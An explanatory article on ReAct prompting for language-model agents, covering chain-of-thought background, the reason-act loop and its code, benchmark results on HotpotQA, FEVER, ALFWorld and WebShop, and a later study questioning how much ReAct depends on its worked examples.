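# ReAct prompting: the reason-then-act loop, its known weaknesses, and its replacement by models that reason natively

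## Language models, reasoning text and tools

ReAct is a method of prompting a large language model to work through a task in small steps. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, issues a command such as a web search, receives the result and then continues. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *ReAct* in October 2022, when researchers mostly treated reasoning and acting in language models as separate topics. It became a common starting point for AI agents. Some models now reason without being prompted to, which replaces part of the method, but agents still act and read the results in a cycle.

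### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic operation is to take a sequence of tokens and output a probability for each token that could come next. To produce a reply, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the usual formula. The probability of a whole text W is a product, in which each factor depends on everything that came earlier:

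p(W) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) × …

The prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies at the start. The context at any moment consists of the prompt, the tokens generated so far and anything the software has inserted. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Text outside the window can affect the next token only through what the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, already encode.

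Prompts often contain worked examples, or exemplars. In few-shot prompting, a handful of exemplars pair inputs with correct outputs, and the model continues the pattern for a new input. The model's weights do not change, so there is no need to train a separate copy for each task. However, the technique can be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Zhao and others in which just reordering the exemplars moved the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, from 54.3% to 93.4% on one classification test. Exemplars also take up space in the context window.

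### Why writing the steps first helps

Wei and colleagues made a small change to few-shot prompting by putting a chain of thought, a few sentences of intermediate reasoning, between each example question and its answer. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then faces a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the exemplar gave only Roger's total. When the exemplar also spelled out that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

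The formula above suggests why. With the steps, the text just before the answer is "3 + 6 =", so "9" is much easier to predict than it would be straight after the question. But a mistake in an early step also stays in the context, and every later token depends on it.

Wei and colleagues tested some other possible explanations on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. To check whether the extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation before it answers, they had it print as many dots as there were characters in the equation the problem called for. Accuracy stayed about where it was without any reasoning. To check whether the exemplars merely help the model draw on relevant knowledge from training, they put the reasoning after the answer, which did no better than the dots. Asking for only the equation did not help much on GSM8K either, though it did help on problems of one or two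 steps. The content of the text and its position both seem to matter, at least for the two models in this comparison. The gains from written reasoning appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

The "scratchpads" of Nye and others were a forerunner of the idea. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as intermediate computations aimed mainly at programs. Models later turned out not to need examples in the prompt to reason this way. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough.

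### Agents and tool calls

A chain of thought is only text, whereas an agent is a system that acts on something outside itself, called its environment, and responds to what happens. The environment might be a website, a database, a game or a kitchen. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent receives an observation oₜ at step t and selects an action aₜ based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of everything it has observed and done so far. When a language model selects the action, this record is text in the context window, and the model chooses by predicting the next tokens.

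The model cannot carry out the action itself. Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes the usual arrangement. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. A separate program runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues generating. Lambert's example program, about a dozen lines long, sends the conversation and a list of tools to the model. If the reply contains no tool call, the program returns the text and stops. Otherwise, it runs each call, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. "Function calling" is a stricter version in which the arguments must fit a format declared in advance, so that software can check them.

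### Reasoning without acting, acting without reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gave a model no way to look anything up. Its typical failure was hallucination, in which the model states something false as if it were fact. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect chain-of-thought attempts at questions about Wikipedia articles, and found hallucinated reasoning or facts in 56% of the incorrect attempts and 14% of the correct ones. Wei and colleagues had found far less of this in arithmetic, where only two of 50 correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The two teams used different models, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a gap in this direction is plausible because an arithmetic word problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, while the Wikipedia questions required outside facts.

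Other groups had language models act, with little or no room for reasoning in words. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow a link, find text in a page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or finish. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up a step and had no other effect. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was a summary. Human judges preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task, but training required about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers.

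SayCan, the system that Ahn and colleagues built at Google, controlled a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, it multiplied the probability the language model gave to that skill as the next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot could carry it out in its current situation. The robot then performed the skill with the highest product. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% and completed 74%. On long tasks, most failures came from the model stopping too early, for instance after fetching one object of two. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that if a skill failed, the model might never receive that information.

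*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap by adding feedback to the prompt after each step, such as whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. Across 120 trials in a real kitchen, the system completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 30.8% for SayCan. When people deliberately made skills fail, SayCan completed nothing in two of the three groups of tasks because it had no explicit way of retrying. Inner Monologue's results depended partly on human helpers, who described the objects in the kitchen. Its model also sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed actions on objects that were not there.

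On longer tasks, such as those in a household game, Yao and colleagues found that a model prompted with only actions and observations failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the house. In one attempt, it kept issuing commands as if a pepper shaker were in the sink when it was not.

The two lines of work overlapped somewhat. Ahn and colleagues tried a version of SayCan that wrote an explanation before its plan, which helped with requests such as one for a drink without caffeine, and Huang and colleagues added a chain of thought to one of their simulated tests. Yao and colleagues argue that the "monologue" in Inner Monologue mostly restated what the robot could observe and what remained to be done. On that reading, ReAct's contribution was to let the model write any kind of reasoning at any point between actions.

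### The test environments

Much of the evidence about ReAct comes from five tests. Shunyu Yao is the first-named author of the ReAct paper and of the papers that introduced two of these tests, WebShop and τ-bench.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". To answer it, a system must first identify the singer, Andrew Wood, and then find his earlier band, Malfunkshun. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using Wikipedia. For example, the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai is refuted by a sentence that describes Kauai as Hawaiian.

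*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game set in simulated houses. It has six types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and 134 of its test games take place in rooms that do not appear in the training games. A failed command produces only the message "Nothing happens", so the agent learns little from it.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places an agent on a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent follows one of 12,087 instructions written by people, and it can type a search or choose a button. The score reflects how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the purchase meets, with a penalty for buying the wrong type of product. Only a full score counts as a success. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, so a failure does not always mean the agent is weak.

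The most recent of the five, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), tests agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer, while the agent consults a policy document and uses tools to read and change a database. After each task, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The check is fast and objective, but it can miss policy violations. For example, an agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm may still pass.

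A customer service agent that succeeds only sometimes is of limited use, so τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that k separate trials of the same task all succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of a task, pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the successes and 70 ways to choose four of the trials, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Here pass@4 would be 100%, because only two trials failed.

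In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. These scores are out of date. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor benchmark with telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, and Lambert lists a 2026 Nvidia model at 92.9 on those tasks. The pass^k measure is still in use, for example in *CAST* (2026).

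### Two meanings of "ReAct"

The name ReAct now covers both a prompt format and a program loop, and an agent can use the loop without the format. In the format, the model writes a visible thought and then an action. The loop is the surrounding software that runs the action, returns the observation and calls the model again. Yao and colleagues use the name for the format in τ-bench, where they compare text labelled "Thought" and "Action" with function calling, although both versions of the agent ran in the same kind of loop, with a limit of 30 actions. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, mean the loop when they call ReAct "a canonical control loop" for tool use through prompting. Lambert's remark that every modern agent still uses ReAct's pattern likewise refers to the interleaving of reasoning and action, which does not require the original labels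 or exemplars.

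## How the ReAct loop works and what its first tests found

### Thoughts as actions

An agent that only acts picks each action aₜ from a set A of commands that its environment understands. For an agent that uses Wikipedia, A might contain every possible search and every possible final answer. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. At each step the model can now either issue a command or write something, and anything it writes is a thought. The two have different effects on the context cₜ. After a command, the environment responds, and the context grows by both the command and the response:

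cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

A thought does not change the environment and brings back no observation, so the context grows only by the thought itself:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought can therefore help only by making a better later action more likely. Yao and colleagues expect thoughts to help because the step from context to action can be "highly implicit" and take a lot of computation. Like written steps in arithmetic, a thought that picks out the relevant date from each of three Wikipedia passages makes the right answer easier to predict. But the definition doesn't require the thought to be true or the action to follow from it.

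The set L is unlimited, and almost everything in it is useless, so an agent that had to discover helpful thoughts by trial and error would probably never find them. Yao and colleagues therefore started with PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, because it already gave sensible text a high probability. Each exemplar in its prompt was a record of a person typing out their reasoning while solving a similar task.

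### One question from start to finish

PaLM-540B was not open to outside researchers in 2022, so *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) provides code that runs the method on GPT-3 instead. The HotpotQA program starts each prompt with an instruction to alternate thoughts, actions and observations, and describes three commands. `Search[entity]` returns the start of the Wikipedia article with that title, or a list of similar titles if none exists. `Lookup[keyword]` returns the next sentence of the current article that contains the keyword, like the "find" function in a browser. `Finish[answer]` submits an answer. The prompt then gives six worked examples and the new question.

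In one of the exemplars, the question mentions a song by the musician Allie Goertz about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and the task is to find whom Matt Groening named him after. A person wrote the exemplar's thoughts and actions, but a model follows the same form when it attempts a new question. The exemplar, slightly shortened, reads as follows.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
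|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question comes down to whom Milhouse is named after, so I only need to search for Milhouse. | `Search[Milhouse]` | Milhouse is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*, created by Matt Groening. |
| 2 | The paragraph does not give the namesake. Maybe I can look up "named after". | `Lookup[named after]` | Result 1 of 1: the namesake is President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
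| 3 | The answer is Richard Nixon. | `Finish[Richard Nixon]` | The episode ends. |

To have a model produce a trajectory like this one, the program first sends the instruction, the exemplars and the question, ending with the label "Thought 1:". The model then writes a thought and an action, following the pattern in the exemplars. The program stops generation as soon as the model produces the label "Observation 1:". Otherwise the model would probably invent a search result, since the exemplars have an observation after every action, and then reason from it.

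The program now has one piece of text, which it cuts in two at the label "Action 1:". The part before the label is the thought, and the part after it is the command `Search[Milhouse]`. The program fetches the Wikipedia page and keeps its first five sentences. It adds the thought, the command and these sentences to the end of the prompt, each with its numbered label, then writes "Thought 2:" and calls the model again with the whole text, so the prompt gets longer, and more expensive to process, at every step. In outline, the program is:

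```
prompt = instruction + exemplars + question
for i = 1 to 7:
    text = model(prompt + "Thought i:", stop at "Observation i:")
    thought, action = split text at "Action i:"
    observation = run(action)
    add thought, action and observation to prompt, with labels
    if action was Finish: return its answer
return an empty answer
```

The rest of the code mostly handles text that does not fit the format. Each call is limited to 100 tokens, so a long thought may reach the limit before the model writes an action. If the action label is missing, the program keeps the first line as the thought and makes a second call whose prompt ends with "Action 1:", which leads the model to write a command. If the Wikipedia code cannot interpret a command, it returns the observation "Invalid action" and the loop continues. After seven steps without an answer, the program submits an empty one, which counts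 as wrong.

The code scores answers by exact match. It ignores capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", then checks whether the answer is identical to the reference, so a correct answer in different words scores zero.

The search tool is deliberately weak. It mostly finds articles by their exact titles and shows only a small part of each. Yao and colleagues wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to work out in words what to look for next. Another human-written example in the paper shows this. The question is which basketball team the Indiana Pacers' 1997–98 head coach had retired from as a player. A lookup of "1997–98" on the Pacers' page finds nothing, so the next thought is to try "1997", which returns a sentence about Larry Bird, formerly of the Boston Celtics.

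### Dense and sparse thoughts

In the Wikipedia tasks, a thought comes before every action, an arrangement Yao and colleagues call dense. Some thoughts in the exemplars split a question into parts or pull a fact from an observation, while others compare two dates, propose a new search or put together the final answer.

Writing a thought before every action would be wasteful in ALFWorld, where a game can take more than 50 steps, many of them routine. The exemplars there include thoughts only where the agent makes a plan or finishes part of it, and the model can generate either a thought or a command as its next line. In Yao's code for the game, a line that begins with "think:" is a thought. A thought has no observation, but the loop adds a reply after every line, so the program answers each thought with "OK." Each thought also uses one of the 49 turns in an attempt.

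Yao and colleagues print one attempt at putting a clean knife on a countertop. In its first two thoughts, the model plans to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop, and lists places where a knife is likely to be. It then makes 11 moves without any thoughts, checking one place after another, until it sees a knife on the second countertop. In each of its three remaining thoughts, it notes that a stage is complete and names the next one. The whole attempt takes 16 commands and five thoughts. The model passes three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening them, which does no harm in this game.

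The action-only agent found the same knife faster. It then tried to clean the knife in the sink while standing at a countertop, and the game replied "Nothing happens". From then on it cycled through the same few commands and never went to the sink. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have recorded that the agent had the knife and needed to go to the sink next.

Because thoughts are ordinary text in the context, a person can also edit them partway through an attempt. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this in an ALFWorld game about a keychain. Without edits, the agent failed after it wrote a false statement in a thought on turn 17. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a thought on turn 23, the agent completed the task. Editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of commands. Yao and colleagues note that this kind of correction is difficult with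 an action-only agent, since changing a few of its commands may not affect its later behavior. They present only this one example and leave systematic study to others, so it is unclear how reliably editing a thought changes an agent's behavior.

### Question answering and fact checking

The scores below come from PaLM-540B and the version of GPT-3 in the published code. Both models are several generations old, so the absolute scores don't measure what current models can do, but comparisons between prompts on the same model are still informative.

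For the Wikipedia tasks, Yao and colleagues randomly picked six HotpotQA questions and three FEVER claims from the training data and wrote out a trajectory for each. Adding more examples did not improve the results. The researchers made the competing prompts by deleting parts of these trajectories. Deleting the thoughts left an action-only prompt, deleting the actions and observations left a chain of thought, and deleting all three left only the question and answer. Because all the prompts contain the same questions, a difference in scores should come mainly from the missing part.

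The one stronger baseline was self-consistency, which has the model write several chains of thought, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and then picks the most common answer. Yao and colleagues used 21 chains per question. They also tried two ways of combining this vote with ReAct. One runs ReAct first and switches to the vote if ReAct has not answered within seven steps, or five for FEVER. The other votes first and switches to ReAct if the winning answer gets less than half the votes, which suggests that the model's memory is unreliable on that question.

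| Method (PaLM-540B, 2022) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote of 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Action only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best systems with task-specific training | 67.5 | 89.5 |

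ReAct alone scored lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA, and slightly lower than the direct-answer prompt, which uses neither written reasoning nor Wikipedia. On FEVER it beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. The results support the claim that thoughts help an agent that is already acting, though only by about two points on each task. Looking things up helped a model that was already reasoning on FEVER but not on HotpotQA, at least with this search tool.

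Yao and colleagues explain the FEVER result by noting that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, so accurate facts matter a great deal. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model accepted the date. ReAct found the article, wrote that the film came out in 2007 and correctly labelled the claim as refuted. The action-only agent retrieved the page with the same search but still labelled the claim as supported.

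Relying on retrieved text can also make a model too cautious. Another claim was that Soyuz was part of the American space program. ReAct searched for both terms, found neither mentioned in the text about the other, and answered that there was not enough information. The model had the relevant fact in its weights, because with the chain-of-thought prompt it wrote that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft, but it still got the answer wrong with that prompt, citing Russia's work with NASA on the International Space Station.

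The combinations did best on both tasks, which is some evidence that retrieved and remembered facts each supply information the other lacks. But some of the improvement over plain ReAct comes from the voting, which alone raised chain of thought from 29.4% to 33.4% on HotpotQA. The better combination on each task beat voting alone by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. Both combinations matched the 21-chain vote using only three to five chains. The surrounding program switches methods by a fixed rule, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as deciding when to switch.

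No prompting method performed nearly as well as the systems with task-specific training. Yao and colleagues report that those systems were trained on about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER, while ReAct's prompts used six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

### Why ReAct failed on HotpotQA questions

To find out why ReAct fell behind, Yao and colleagues sorted 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct attempts by hand, and did the same for chain of thought. Hallucination made up 56% of chain of thought's failures but none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. In the remaining failures, 29% for ReAct and 28% for chain of thought, the answer was essentially right but did not match the reference answer. For example, "Psych" was marked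 wrong because the reference answer was a whole phrase describing the television series *Psych*.

These are percentages of the failures, and both methods failed on about 70% of questions. Across all questions, ReAct made reasoning errors on roughly 34% and chain of thought on roughly 11%, while chain of thought hallucinated on about 40%. The samples are small, and Yao and colleagues did the sorting themselves and do not report whether others would have agreed on the categories.

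One typical reasoning error came on a question that listed most of the cast of the musical *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who had appeared with them. The obvious first step is to look up the musical, but ReAct planned to search for every person in the list and started with Harvey Fierstein, then Linda Hart. Yao and colleagues attribute such errors to the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less freedom in how it arranges its reasoning. A search that returns nothing useful can also disrupt the model's reasoning, and it then has trouble forming a new plan.

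In one type of reasoning error, which Yao and colleagues saw only in ReAct, the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and never gets out of the loop. They do not say how many of the errors were loops. They suspect the cause is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This is plausible because repeated text in the context makes another repetition more likely, and greedy decoding has no randomness that might break the pattern. Extra steps would not have helped much, because fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA answers came from attempts that used all seven steps.

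ReAct's correct answers were also more trustworthy. Made-up reasoning or facts appeared in 6% of them, compared with 14% for chain of thought. If only correct answers with sound reasoning count, the scores become about 26% for ReAct and 25% for chain of thought. With samples of 50, that is effectively a tie, but ReAct's deficit on HotpotQA may come largely from chain-of-thought answers that were correct by luck.

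ReAct also got some answers right by luck. One question asked which of two board games, *San Marco* and *About Time*, came out first. The search for San Marco returned a result about a district of Venice, and the search for About Time returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* was a film from 2013 and concluded that *San Marco* was older, which happened to be correct.

According to the paper's abstract, ReAct overcomes both hallucination and the spread of errors through a chain of reasoning. The hand-sorted attempts support the claim about hallucination for questions about Wikipedia, but they do not really support the claim about errors, because many attempts went wrong in their reasoning or got stuck.

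Exact match may also have slightly understated ReAct's performance. Yao and colleagues found a question about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. ReAct was the only one of the four prompts to retrieve the current figure, which differed from the outdated reference answer. The paper does not estimate how common such cases are.

### Household chores and shopping

The case for thoughts is much stronger in the two tasks where an agent must act over many steps. For each of ALFWorld's six types of chore, Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories and built six prompts, one for each ordered pair of trajectories. The action-only prompts used the same trajectories without the thoughts. (The action-only prompt printed for the cleaning chore still contains one thought, apparently by mistake. If that had any effect, it probably helped the action-only agent.) They tested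 all the prompts on the same 134 games.

For WebShop, each prompt had a single exemplar, and the test consisted of 500 shopping instructions.

| Method (PaLM-540B except where noted, 2022) | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) | WebShop average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best prompt | 71 | 40.0 | 66.6 |
| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57 | – | – |
| Inner Monologue style, best prompt | 53 | – | – |
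| Action only, best prompt | 45 | 30.1 | 62.3 |
| Imitation learning (a separate trained model) | 37 | 29.1 | 59.9 |
| Human experts | – | 59.6 | 82.1 |

On ALFWorld, even the worst ReAct prompt solved 48% of the games, more than the best action-only prompt. Yao and colleagues compared the two methods prompt by prompt and found that adding thoughts produced a relative increase in the success rate of 33% to 90%, with an average of 62%. This is good evidence that thoughts helped this model on these games, but the benefit was uneven. On chores that involve two objects, the best prompts for the two methods tied at 41%.

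The 71% figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the prompt that scored best on the test games themselves. A new prompt written the same way should be expected to score closer to 57%. The range from 48% to 71% is also wide for prompts that differ only in the choice and order of their two exemplars, although Yao and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of prompt.

The paper's best-known claim is that ReAct beat imitation learning on ALFWorld by 34 percentage points. This compares the best ReAct prompt with the best of eight runs of BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore. The average ReAct prompt was ahead by 20 points. Micheli and Fleuret had already achieved much better results than BUTLER by training GPT-2, a much smaller language model, on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues mention this system in a footnote but left it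 out of the comparison because it was trained on all the chores together. The results show that a large model prompted with two exemplars could beat one specialised agent, which was surprising in 2022, but they do not show that prompting was better than training in general.

Yao and colleagues also tested which thoughts matter by rewriting the exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, the robot system by Huang and colleagues. In this version the model writes a thought at almost every step, but it can only break down the current goal or restate the current subgoal. It cannot note that a subgoal is complete, work out the next one or suggest where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of the games, compared with 71% for ReAct.

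In the game with the knife, this agent's first thought was that it needed to find a clean knife, although cleaning the knife was part of the task. It put the dirty knife on the countertop and then kept trying to put it there again. So having more thoughts did not make up for their narrower content. The rewritten exemplars changed both the number and the content of the thoughts, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The restricted version did better than ReAct on cleaning chores, where its best prompt solved 68% and ReAct's best solved 58%. The experiment tests a prompt modelled on Inner Monologue, not the robot system itself.

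In WebShop, the action-only prompt matched the trained agents, one of which had learned from 1,012 human demonstrations. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by another ten points. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose by only about four points, so the thoughts may have helped mainly by turning nearly correct purchases into correct ones.

One task was to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The action-only agent opened the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent compared three results in a thought and chose a better one. Just before buying, it wrote that the pack of six seemed good to buy, but then clicked on the pack of 16. The purchase had the right flavour and pack size and earned full marks, even though the action did not match the thought.

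Both agents were well short of the human experts, who looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

### Other models and finetuning

Most of these comparisons used a single model. Yao and colleagues also tried ReAct on GPT-3, which scored higher than PaLM-540B on ALFWorld (78.4% to 70.9%) and on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions (30.8% to 29.4%). They concluded that the method works across models. A later table in *ReAct Prompting* covers all four tasks and shows GPT-3 behind on FEVER (54% to 62.2%) and WebShop (35.8% to 40%). Both sets of results show that another large model could follow the format, but neither includes action-only or chain-of-thought prompts for GPT-3, so they don't show how much the thoughts contributed to its scores.

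PaLM-540B scored 29.4% on the HotpotQA sample, two points higher than in the main experiment. That difference is as large as the gap between ReAct and chain of thought in the main experiment, so small differences between scores from separate sets of questions do not mean much.

Smaller models could not learn the format from examples in the prompt. With PaLM models of 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompts on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. They also note that complex tasks with many possible actions may need more examples than fit in the context window.

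Finetuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a particular task, avoids both problems. Writing thousands of trajectories by hand would have been slow, so Yao and colleagues had PaLM-540B generate them with the ReAct prompt and kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer. The smaller models learned to produce the entire trajectory from the question alone. For comparison, the researchers finetuned other copies on 3,000 examples in each of the other formats.

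After finetuning, ReAct went from worst to best. The 8-billion-weight model with ReAct finetuning beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-weight model, and the 62-billion-weight model, finetuned the same way, beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Action-only finetuning also did much better than finetuning on direct answers or chains of thought. Yao and colleagues suggest that finetuning on answers or chains of thought mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas ReAct and action-only finetuning teach it how to find facts on Wikipedia. The training runs fit this explanation, since models learning to act kept improving for 4,000 steps, while the others soon began to get worse.

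Filtering by the final answer takes little work because no one has to read the reasoning, but it also keeps trajectories that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. These made up about 6% of the correct trajectories in the hand-sorted sample. Yao and colleagues tried finetuning only on HotpotQA and suggested combining ReAct with reinforcement learning as a next step, an early move towards models that learn to reason through training instead of from a prompt.

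## How much ReAct depends on its worked examples

ReAct's largest early gains were on ALFWorld, the game of household chores. Every prompt there contained two complete worked examples of the type of chore the model was about to attempt, such as two heating chores before a heating chore. The examples showed the model how to write thoughts, but they also gave it a nearly complete solution to copy. Yao and colleagues did not report any test with examples from a different type of chore.

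In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tried to separate the two kinds of help. They reused the published ReAct code for ALFWorld and changed only the worked examples. Their four main models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They ran the GPT-3.5 models on all 134 test games but, to save money, ran GPT-4 and Claude on only 60, ten of each type.

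Claude scored zero with the original prompt, so the researchers also added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%, so they left it out for the OpenAI models.

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the exemplars and the new task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts say. In their view, the model is doing "approximate retrieval" from its prompt instead of reasoning. Their evidence that similarity matters is much stronger than their evidence that the thoughts don't.

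### Moving and rewriting the thoughts

In one printed example, the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. The original version has a plan at the start and another short thought once the agent has the apple. The table gives a sample line from each altered version and the percentage of games each model completed.

| Change to the exemplars | Sample line | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
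|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct) | "Next, I need to put it in/on sidetable 1." | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it." | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Moved to the start, names removed | "Once I find the object, next I need to take it." | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
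| Order within thoughts reversed | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple" | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Two failed commands added | `close cabinet 2`, then "Nothing happens" | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands with explanations | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3." | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The standard error of a success rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 50% success rate over 60 games, that is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way. Two such scores need to differ by about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For 134 games, the threshold is about 12 points. These thresholds assume the two runs are independent samples, and are probably a little lower if both prompts faced the same games.

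Moving all the thoughts to the start raised the three OpenAI models' scores by 17 to 20 points, which is probably a real improvement. Claude's score fell by 6.6 points, but that is only four games out of 60 and could easily be chance.

A later version of the paper shows how thoughts in the middle of a task can do harm. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With the original prompt, it found the pencil and went to a shelf, but then wrote that the shelf was empty and it needed a different one. It rejected the next shelf, which had a mug on it, and kept rejecting shelves until it failed. With the whole plan at the start, the agent succeeded. It also succeeded when its only thought was a generic plan, without names, to find "the object" and put it in "the desired location".

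So ReAct's alternation of thoughts and actions was not necessary in ALFWorld, and some models did worse with it than when they planned once. But the thoughts were only moved, with nearly the same content, so the result doesn't show that an agent can do without them.

The placebo test measures the effect of content more directly, and its results are mixed. Neither GPT-3.5 model changed by more than four points. GPT-4 rose by 13 points, which is within the margin of error for 60 games. The only clear change was in Claude, which fell from 56.6% to 30% when unhelpful thoughts replaced useful ones. That fall goes against the paper's conclusion. Claude also fell to 30% when its exemplars contained only explanations of failed commands.

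The test with reversed sentences is hard to interpret. Scores hardly changed, which Verma and colleagues take as a sign that the models were not using the thoughts. But the reversed sentences contain the same information, so a model that did use them could also score about the same.

### Exemplars from a different chore

The other alterations make the exemplars less like the new task. The thoughts stay in place, and the new game itself does not change.

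| Change to the exemplars | Example | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct) | Two heating exemplars for a heating game | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | "fridge" becomes "refrigerator" | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location and pointless moves | The agent searches the same tables twice | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
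| Shortest possible solution | The agent goes straight to the bin with the apple | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Six exemplars, one per type of chore | The matching exemplar comes last | 32.0 | too long for the model | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One exemplar from another chore | One "put" and one heating exemplar for a heating game | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
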